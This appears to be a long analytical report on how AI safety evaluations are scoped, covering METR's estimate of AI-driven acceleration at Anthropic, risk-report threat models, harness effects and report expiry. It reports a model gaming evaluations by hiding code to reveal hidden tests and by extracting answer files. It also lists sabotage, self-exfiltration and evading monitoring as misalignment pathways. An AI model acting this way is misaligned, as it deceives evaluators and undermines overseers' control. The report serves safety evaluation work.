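The result was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

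The data included three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The result is higher than Anthropic's own figure of 1.7 because the data included the newest models.

The choice of curve matters as well. METR's calculation attributes all the extra progress to a faster rate, but some of it could be a single jump. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than its earlier Opus family, during the period of faster growth. A larger model might score higher without the company's research having sped up at all. One way to allow for this is to fit

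$$I(t) = a + bt + J\,m(t) + c\,\max(0,\,t - t_0)$$

where *I* is the index, *t* is time, *b* is the old rate and *c* is the extra rate after the date *t*₀. The term *m(t)* is 1 for Mythos models and 0 for the others, so *J* is the size of the jump. The acceleration is then (*b* + *c*)/*b*. If an analyst leaves out *J*, any jump will make *c* look larger than it is.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's public chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the later trend was 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. This is a quick refit of a published chart, so it deserves less weight than METR's analysis, but it shows that a plausible alternative lowers the estimated acceleration without removing it. The user accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone as the explanation.

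Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that METR also tried other methods, and that its estimate varied by more than the confidence interval suggests.

| Estimate of the acceleration | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, in September |
| 1.63 times, after a jump | dprkay's refit of METR's chart |
| 1.7 times | Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 |
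| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's measurement, with unreleased models |
| About twice | METR's overall judgement |

The last row of the table is a different kind of estimate from the one above it. After considering all the evidence, including what it could not publish, METR judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that it "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz summarises this as a confidence interval and Infobae as a range within which the figure could lie, but METR's wording is looser than either, because METR doesn't say how likely the true figure is to fall between 1.3 and 3. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project accepted "about twice", but not all of them did.

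### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

Anthropic's models could have improved faster for an ordinary reason, such as having more money to spend on computers. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in 2026. An outsider could reasonably have suspected that this revenue growth explained the whole change.

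METR had the records to test whether faster growth in training compute explained the acceleration, and was confident that it did not. This is probably the best example of what the investigation gained from its access, because public benchmark data could not have settled the point.

It was harder to show that AI was responsible. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had likely played a large part in late 2025. Infobae reports that METR put AI's share at about 80 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, instead of twice.

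Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

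METR found no sign that shortages of data, computing power or research ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about these possible bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its final view. If METR had covered many questions, it would probably have had time to form only the first of those views.

### What METR could not settle

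The AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR was less sure how far the acceleration extended to broader, less clearly defined work.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks. He cites internal data from OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so he hasn't refuted METR's estimate, but he gives a good reason not to assume that models improving twice as fast on the index are becoming useful twice as fast.

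The estimate also depends on the starting rate. METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the normal rate was 18, the acceleration would be 1.6 times. METR's estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index has at times understated growth in real-world impact.

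METR acknowledged that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. A second analysis of the same records would be most useful if it used different methods and explained why its estimate differed.

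Two weeks after the assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Investigators who can answer a narrow question now may therefore soon be unable to, even with good access.

### Did the answer change anyone's mind?

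*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) called the assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, and her reasoning draws a lot from a single number.

She treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in algorithms that get more out of the same computers. If growth in training compute stays the same, algorithms must do all the extra work. Let *s* be the share of past progress that came from algorithms. To double the overall rate, the rate of algorithmic progress has to rise by a factor of

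$$\frac{1+s}{s}$$

This is 3 if algorithms accounted for half of past progress, and 2.5 if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because she is uncertain how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

Researchers also need computers for experiments, so making people faster doesn't speed up algorithmic progress by the same amount. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour. Researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to double or triple that rate. Since discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, Cotra suggests that the figure may now be about 10. She notes that this is close to the factor of 12 that staff reported, although METR's low opinion of those polls makes the match less impressive.

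The calculation also magnifies any error in the original estimate. Suppose that half of past progress came from algorithms and that AI caused the whole acceleration. Researchers would then need to be about 2.6 times as fast to make progress 1.3 times as fast, and 25 times as fast to make it 3 times as fast. Both figures are consistent with what METR said would not surprise it, so the assessment supports Cotra's general direction much better than her figure of 10.

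Other people had said beforehand what would change their minds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one researcher's view that a true fourfold gain was very unlikely, and that believing in it would make him expect extremely capable AI radically sooner. A prediction like this makes a narrow report more useful, because readers can check whether new evidence meets the stated condition, and the person who made the prediction can't easily claim to have expected that evidence all along.

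But Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, because he already believed that AI was speeding up research. The same result can matter much more to one side of a dispute than to the other.

The assessment also mattered to a company decision. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, a company reaches it when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's measurement is consistent with both views, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below 2.

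### What a single question leaves out

Even a perfect answer about acceleration would not have shown whether Anthropic's models were likely to sabotage its research, or whether a terrorist could use them to make a weapon. If most people read only one independent report on a company, they may assume that it covers the greatest dangers.

Whoever chooses the question can choose one that is likely to produce a favourable result. A developer with excellent biological safeguards and poor computer security could invite experts to examine only the safeguards, then publish a good result that is accurate in every sentence. Anthropic invited METR, which was free to reach unwelcome conclusions, but outsiders cannot know what METR would have found if it had asked about something else.

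A report can leave out models as well as risks. METR (2025) planned to assess each company "as an entity" instead of one model at a time. In the acceleration assessment, the newest evidence came from models that customers could not use, so anyone who relied on the cards for released models would have learned about those systems late or not at all.

Finally, separate reports make it easier to miss a weakness that affects several risks. Three teams might each assume that the company's monitors would notice a misbehaving model, and nobody would be assigned to examine what happens if the monitors fail.

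### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's pilot report dealt only with sabotage by two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records. The August 2026 edition has three main threat models: AI systems that act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. (The count is four if known and novel weapons are separate, as they are in Anthropic's thresholds.)

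For each threat model, Anthropic discusses the relevant models' capabilities and behavior, its own safeguards and how large it thinks the risk is. Mowshowitz notes that it also looks ahead and makes recommendations for the whole industry. The report covers Anthropic's internal models as well as its released ones. As of 15 July, the most capable was the unreleased Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

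The section on misaligned AI has the most formal argument. Anthropic first lists eight ways in which a model with powerful access could contribute to a catastrophe:

- It could do safety research badly on purpose, or undermine particular safety projects.
- It could put hidden flaws in code to help later models, or corrupt their training data.
- It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission.
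- It could undermine research at other AI developers, or the decisions of major governments.

Anthropic then divides the total expected harm into three parts: harm that arises naturally through one of these eight pathways, harm that arises naturally in some other way, and harm from misalignment that somebody created deliberately. It subdivides the first part by whether the misalignment is already known, whether it would appear almost everywhere or only in particular situations, and how severe it would be.

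This lets Anthropic give a different reason for each estimate, whereas a single rating of "low" would have hidden the difference. It accepts that its models show some known misalignment, but argues that the examples so far are not catastrophic and that it would probably limit the damage in time. It thinks severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to exist, but is only somewhat confident that it could prevent the harm if such misalignment did exist.

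Many of these arguments depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately get around the oversight it relies on. If that claim is true, the lack of observed sabotage is good evidence that little has occurred, but several reassuring conclusions would lose their support if it were false.

The best argument for a broad report is that a reader can see when one premise supports much of the case and give it extra attention. If a new model learned to plan without leaving any written trace, Anthropic would have to reconsider its estimates for several pathways at once, whereas teams writing separate reports might each update only their own estimates.

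The threat models also affect one another. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. That result belongs to the section on automated research, but it is also relevant to sabotage, because a model that does more of the company's research has more chances to undermine it.

### Where the broad report is thin

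Anthropic's argument that its eight pathways are enough is weak. Anthropic essentially says that it thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found these eight. Nobody can prove that a list of dangers is complete, but Anthropic could have given readers more confidence by asking an outside team to make its own list and publishing the differences.

The three threat models in the 186-page report have a similar problem, because none of them covers people using AI to attack computer systems, such as those of hospitals or power grids. Anthropic confined the report to risks it regards as catastrophic and gave priority to these three. That is a sensible reason to leave out everyday errors and perhaps job losses, which it studies elsewhere, but a less convincing reason to leave out cyberattacks. Anthropic puts special cybersecurity safeguards on its own products, and OpenAI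 considers cybersecurity serious enough to have its own Critical threshold.

Writing a broad report still requires deciding which risks are serious enough to include. Omissions may even be harder to notice than in a narrow report, because a long document looks complete.

Assessing the whole system also leaves less time for each part. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5. METR later investigated one subject, automated research, by comparing that section of the report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

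### Reports about a method or an event

A narrow report can assess a developer's testing rather than a model's abilities. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) anyone can download. An attacker could retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, so OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity, then measured how dangerous it was.

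METR and other outside experts reviewed OpenAI's method for retraining gpt-oss. It made sense to review the method separately, because if OpenAI had retrained the model badly, the reassuring scores that followed would have been worthless. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11 of them. Reviewers who see a method before the developer has finished with it can improve the tests instead of only objecting to the final report. The drawback is that readers may mistake approval of the method for approval of the model.

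Before investigating the Hugging Face incident, METR had published a list of questions that an inquiry into a serious incident should answer. Readers could compare that list with the findings of the investigation, which METR calls "brief", and see what was still unknown. This is difficult when investigators choose their questions after learning the facts.

An account of one incident can correct a broader argument, even though it can't show how often such incidents happen. In its risk report, Anthropic argued that severe misalignment would be unlikely in models not deliberately trained to misbehave, but added that the Hugging Face incident had made it less confident of this.

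### Choosing a question worth disputing

People can disagree strongly about a question whose answer would change nothing. A team planning a narrow report could therefore first ask each side how likely it thinks each answer is and what it would believe if that answer proved correct.

Suppose that one group puts the chance of some disaster at 40 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent, and an evaluator proposes a test. The worried group sees a 50 per cent chance of a positive result, and would move to 50 per cent after a positive result or 30 per cent after a negative one. The sceptical group sees a 25 per cent chance of a positive result, and would move to 28 per cent or 4 per cent. The gap between the groups would shrink from 30 points to 22 after a positive result and to 26 after a negative one, so the test is worth running. If neither group would move by more than a point, the evaluator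 should look for another question.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a similar exercise with real people. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants were split between a concerned group of experts in the field, who put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and a sceptical group, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, who put it at 0.12 per cent.

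The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts. One question was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close the gap between their forecasts by about 5 per cent, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20.

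This result suggests that one good report is unlikely to end the argument about AI risk. The study was small, and its participants were forecasting an outcome many decades away. People who disagree about something nearer, such as whether a company has crossed a threshold, may find it easier to agree on a decisive test. Still, the most useful questions that 22 motivated people could find would explain little of their disagreement, so authors should be modest about what their own question will settle.

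A question can also be worth answering because a decision depends on it. This was true of the acceleration question, because Anthropic's policy attached consequences to crossing a threshold of twice the earlier rate. Internal records could also rule out at least one rival explanation. But the question was less suited to a precise answer. An evaluator who knows that the threshold is 2 should ask before starting whether the available data could distinguish 1.7 from 2.3. If not, the report may still inform the public, but it probably won't settle what the company has to do.

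### Reviewing a broad report one section at a time

A developer can write a broad report and let different outsiders examine different parts of it. METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's sections on automated research. In its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not consider its evidence adequate. METR judged each of the section's major claims on three counts, including whether Anthropic had provided enough information to support it (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

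METR's review of the August report benefited from being part of the larger investigation of acceleration, because METR could read the section alongside internal data it had already spent weeks studying. It published the two documents on the same day. Other specialists can cover other subjects. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes SecureBio as carrying out narrow reviews for Anthropic, which suits its expertise in biological risks.

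This arrangement keeps the developer responsible for the whole account while giving reviewers a manageable task. But it can leave gaps between sections. A reviewer of automated research may have no reason to check the claim about covert capabilities, even though other parts of the report rely on it. The choice of threat models may fall outside every reviewer's section. Some readers will hear that METR reviewed the report and assume it examined all 186 pages.

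An additional reviewer could address most of this by examining only the assumptions that sections share and the risks that no section covers. That person would need less specialist knowledge than the other reviewers but more freedom to ask why something is missing.

A broad report is better when a developer has to decide whether to keep using or selling a model, because a neglected danger can do as much harm as a well-known one. A narrow report is better when informed people disagree about a specific question and new evidence could plausibly change a decision. Section reviews suit the common case where a developer already publishes a broad report and there are few outside experts. Reviewers should start with the section where a mistake would most damage the overall conclusion, which may not be the one the developer most wants them to read.

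## How should the scope be chosen and stated?

Whether a report covers one question or a whole company, its authors have to choose which models, risks and dates to include. A poor choice can leave out the most important danger. Even a good choice can mislead if the authors don't state it, because readers will make their own assumptions about what the report covers.

### Starting from the decision

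The easiest way to choose a scope is to start from a decision. Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a model next month, and its evaluators have 12 working weeks between them. They list the threat models that could affect the decision, score each for severity, and estimate the chance that testing for it would change what the developer does. Multiplying the two gives a rough value for each test. The figures below are invented.

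| Threat model | Severity (0 to 100) | Chance that testing changes the decision | Value of the test | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model to attack hospital computers. | 30 | 20% | 6 | 4 |
| A novice uses it to make a known biological weapon. | 100 | 5% | 5 | 6 |
| It sabotages the developer's own research. | 100 | 1% | 1 | 8 |
| Swindlers use it to write convincing emails. | 5 | 2% | 0.1 | 1 |

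The hospital attack ranks first, even though the weapon would do far more harm, because the evaluators are less sure what they will find when they test for it. But the scores are guesses, and the weapons test would rank first if its chance of changing the decision were 7 per cent instead of 5. The evaluators should therefore treat the two tests as equally urgent and do both.

Sabotage scores low because the developer's staff have already been using the model for weeks, so cancelling the release would do little to stop the model from undermining their research. The developer still needs a report on sabotage, but earlier, when it decides whether staff may use the model.

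The evaluators could spend their two remaining weeks looking for dangers that aren't on the list. Mowshowitz worries that a company that picks a few threat models will neglect the rest. He also gives a developer little credit for dealing with the dangers on its list if it designed its safeguards with that list in mind.

Authors should record why they dropped each of the other threat models. They may have good evidence that a risk is small, or they may have no good way to test it, and only the first should reassure a reader. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) explained that it had focused on the model's capabilities rather than its alignment because limited capability was the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. METR added that it expects alignment to matter more as models improve, so readers know that this reason may not hold for later models.

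Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why Anthropic evaluates only part of what its threshold for automated research covers. The threshold applies to any field where fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because that field probably suits current models best, is easier to assess, and could speed up progress towards all the other threats. Readers who disagree can still see what Anthropic left out and what would make it reconsider.

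Exclusions are harder to notice when they are part of a definition. Anthropic's threat model for misaligned AI leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. Mowshowitz objects that much of the harm at OpenAI before and during the Hugging Face attack was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. Someone who reads that misalignment risk is low could easily assume that the estimate covers such accidents.

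### Official advice on objectives

Governments have begun to publish advice on what evaluators should decide before testing. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators who run automated tests. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Kenya.

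The Network recommends that evaluators take three steps before running the tests. First, they should decide why they are testing, for example to compare several models or to assess how much a model could help a hacker. Second, they should define exactly what they want to measure, say which aspects they have excluded, and plan to measure any distinct components separately. Third, they should explain why their tasks and metrics fit that definition and where the fit is poor. They should also state the purpose in their report.

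For a fuller treatment of objectives, the Network refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also draws on three NIST principles for designing a test around its objective. The test should allow meaningful comparisons, resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, and be worth the resources it takes.

These principles can conflict, and the Network's advice on comparing models helps. Evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but whether they should also give every model the same prompts and settings depends on the objective. Identical settings make sense for finding out which model does best with a particular prompt, but less sense for finding out the most a model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

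The guide clearly states its own narrow scope. It excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other guides, including NIST's. Claims about catastrophic risk depend heavily on these kinds of evidence, so an evaluator who followed the guide perfectly could still have no official advice on the hardest part of the report.

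### What a scope statement should include

A scope statement begins by identifying the exact model. A name is often not enough. METR, for instance, received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. The Network warns that the same underlying model may also have materially different capabilities depending on which company runs it, for instance because some companies limit how much text it can take in.

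The statement should also specify the harness, the tools and whether the safeguards were on, and it may need to specify for which users. According to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models without the bioweapon filters over 11 months. A test of the filters in the public product would have been accurate for customers but would not have applied to those contractors.

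The computing budget includes how long the model could reason and how many attempts it had. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The 89 per cent figure is relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise success, and the 20 per cent figure to a customer who needs the right answer first time. If a report gives either figure without the number of attempts, readers can't tell which case it applies to.

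A rate can be meaningless if the report leaves out the period or the types of test it covers. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models had unintended access to the internet, and found three incidents in which they had broken into real websites, or about one in 47,000 runs. But if all three had happened in 3,000 runs of one kind of hacking test, the rate for that test would be one in 1,000. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully specified which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered.

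The list of risks should be equally precise. Anthropic (2026) published a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Three days later it clarified that some paragraphs concerned only alignment failures similar to those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks. It also clarified that its red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Anyone who read the update before these corrections could have read it as a broader assurance than Anthropic intended.

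Authors should at least outline the evidence they saw and say whether the conclusion extends to other models. They also need to state their rule for scoring attempts if a reasonable evaluator could have chosen a different one.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies to score better without properly solving the task. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

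| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By excluding them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

With a score of 11.3 hours, Sol would be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. With a score of 270 hours, it could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. So the scoring rule affects which company appears to have the better model.

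Counting cheating as failure measures how well Sol does the work it was given, which is what an employer would want to know. It may understate what Sol could do if it were also willing to break rules outside the test. Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for a month of engineering when it may only have found an answer file. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

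These numbers are unreliable even when the rule is stated. METR also thinks that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get different results with the same rule. METR considered none of the three time horizons robust and instead based its judgement about OpenAI's Critical threshold on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A scope statement for that judgement should list those two kinds of evidence first, because a reader who sees only the time horizons will wrongly assume that the judgement rests on them.

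### GPT-6 Astra's harness and reasoning effort

The harness explains only part of the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
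| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Astra's well-known scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent were measured with different harnesses and at different effort levels, maximum for the first and high for the second. The 37.2-point gap therefore combines the effects of both changes. At the same effort, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points, so it would be wrong to say that the better harness raises the score by 37 points, even though both scores are correct.

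A cost limit would have changed the comparison again. Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, and its best with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817. With a limit of $20,000 per run, ARC Prize would have had four results with the Provider Adapter and none with the Standard harness.

The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses "compaction" to manage long histories. OpenAI had already criticized a set-up without these features. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled the company, since the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the scores. This is a fair objection to treating the Standard score as a limit on ability, but the score can still be used to compare models if they all get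 the same harness.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW made this mistake in its own launch coverage, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That comparison makes Astra's score nearly 13 times as high as Sol's. With the Standard harness for both, it is 8 times as high. If OpenAI's settings would also have tripled Sol's score, the ratio with both models' memory features on would be only about 4. Astra is much better in every case, but these ratios give very different pictures of how fast OpenAI's models are improving.

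### A scope statement for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize publishes nearly all the information a reader needs, though it is spread across a long page. A scope statement could put it in one place, like this:

> ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on the Semi-Private games of ARC-AGI-3. With the Standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, Astra scored 62.7 per cent at maximum reasoning effort, for $26,098. With the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and manages long histories, it scored 99.9 per cent at high effort, for $18,817. Each score is the best from six effort settings, excluding runs in which Astra could write and execute its own code. The first score is suited to comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the second to judging what Astra can do with OpenAI's memory features. Both measure exploring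 and planning in closed games with fixed rules. They do not show how well Astra handles open-ended work, whether it is dangerous, or whether its safeguards are effective. ARC Prize studied replays and Astra's notes, but could not see its hidden reasoning. The results apply only to this model with these harnesses.

The scope statement is short enough to print beside a score. Even a newspaper with little space could write "62.7 per cent with the standard harness".

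The same care should apply to comparisons with people. ARC Prize found that Astra, run with the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt on this result, but the quotation doesn't mention the harness. A reader who sees the 96 per cent beside the score of 62.7 would reasonably wonder how a model that often fails to finish the games could be more efficient at them than people.

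### Coverage dates

Authors need time to analyse evidence and check their text, so a long report is always somewhat out of date when it appears. Readers can use the coverage date to see how out of date it is. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had a coverage date of 15 July and appeared on 14 August. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, so when the report appeared, it didn't cover a model that customers had been using for three weeks.

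Mowshowitz says a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. On Anthropic's own capability index, its best internal model, the unreleased Model 2, was 1.5 points ahead of its predecessor, Mythos 5. He estimates that this lead represents about a month of progress, roughly as long as the lag, though he suspects the index understates the difference.

Leaving out Opus 5 probably didn't affect the risk report's conclusion, because Anthropic judged in the Opus 5 system card that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. But readers of the risk report had to find the system card to learn this. Authors could solve the problem by writing a short first-page note in the week of publication, listing any new models and serious incidents since the coverage date and stating whether they change the conclusion.

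Simply writing faster would be a riskier solution. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams wanted more time to improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Rushed elicitation tends to produce low scores, which look reassuring on dangerous tasks, though a critic could see the extension as a company relaxing a rule it had just broken.

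### Extending a conclusion to other models

Developers release models too often to write a full analysis for each one. Anthropic's policy therefore suggests that a developer might provide a single analysis for a broad category of models. Such an analysis needs an extension clause, which states the conditions under which its conclusion also applies to a model the developer hasn't studied in full.

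Anthropic (2025) included such a clause in its pilot report on sabotage. It based its argument on evidence about Claude Opus 4 and left out most of what it had learned after that model's release so that the argument would be easy to apply to later models. The report ended with the conditions that a future model would have to meet, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 met them.

METR extended a conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-5 to a more capable model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had found that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating independently. METR therefore checked whether the new model was an incremental improvement. Its time horizon was 162 minutes (range 75 to 350), which was on trend. METR also found no changes critical to risk in the model's architecture, in what it could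 access, or in the behaviour its training rewarded. These checks matter because a model could score as expected and still have learned to hide its reasoning.

Whether a safety conclusion about one model extends to another depends on why the first model was safe enough. If it was not capable enough in some area to be dangerous, a model that is less capable in that area should be safe for the same reason. If safeguards made it safe, the conclusion extends only to models with equally good safeguards. If it was safe because it behaved well, lower capability is not enough to extend the conclusion, since different training could have made the other model behave worse. Anthropic appears to recognise this in the Opus 5 card, which says both that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties.

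A condition based on "overall" capability can still overlook a large gain in one ability. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index, but 12.5 percentage points ahead on the test of substituting for the company's researchers. A clause covering any model within two points on the index would have applied to Model 2 despite that gain, its largest reported improvement. Authors should write the condition in terms of the ability that the conclusion depends on.

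Readers also have to notice which models an extended claim doesn't cover. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that Anthropic's February claims cover Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they don't cover Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview by the time METR published its review in May. Anyone who read then that the risk was "very low" and assumed this described Anthropic's best model would have been mistaken.

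### When a report should expire

A report can become unreliable even if nobody has found an error in it. Authors who rule out a capability can estimate how long the claim will last from the trend in that capability. If the ability doubles every *d* months, the time until a similar developer's newest model could reach the threshold is roughly

$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{upper end of the estimate}}\right)$$

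Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, the current model's confidence interval extends up to 20 hours, and horizons double every four months. The claim would then hold for about four months from the coverage date, so if the report takes a month to publish, only about three months remain when it comes out.

This expiry date applies to claims about a developer's models in general. A claim about one unchanged model can last longer, but it should still expire if someone finds a much better harness, the developer weakens the safeguards, or an incident contradicts one of the premises.

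A conclusion should also expire when another conclusion it depends on changes. In the Opus 5 card of 24 July, Anthropic compared the model with Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that three weeks later, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents and raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The new estimate doesn't prove the finding on Fable 5 wrong, but Anthropic should tell readers of the Opus 5 card whether that finding still stands, because they have no reason to look for the answer in a different report.

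When a conclusion expires, readers should stop relying on it until the authors have checked it again, though it may still be true.

### Reports for each release and reports for each period

Companies publish system cards when customers need them, but the cards don't have to cover models that a company keeps internal, such as Model 2, which Axios reports Anthropic has no plans to release. They can also miss changes in the company's own conduct. For example, no release would have required Anthropic to disclose that its contractors were working without bioweapon filters.

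Periodic reports on a whole company can cover both public and internal models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's risk reports cover every publicly deployed model, and any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. The disadvantage of periodic reports is that their evidence gets old before the next edition. If reports come out every six months, and the evidence is one month old at publication, it will be seven months old just before the next edition. If they come out every three months, it will be four months old.

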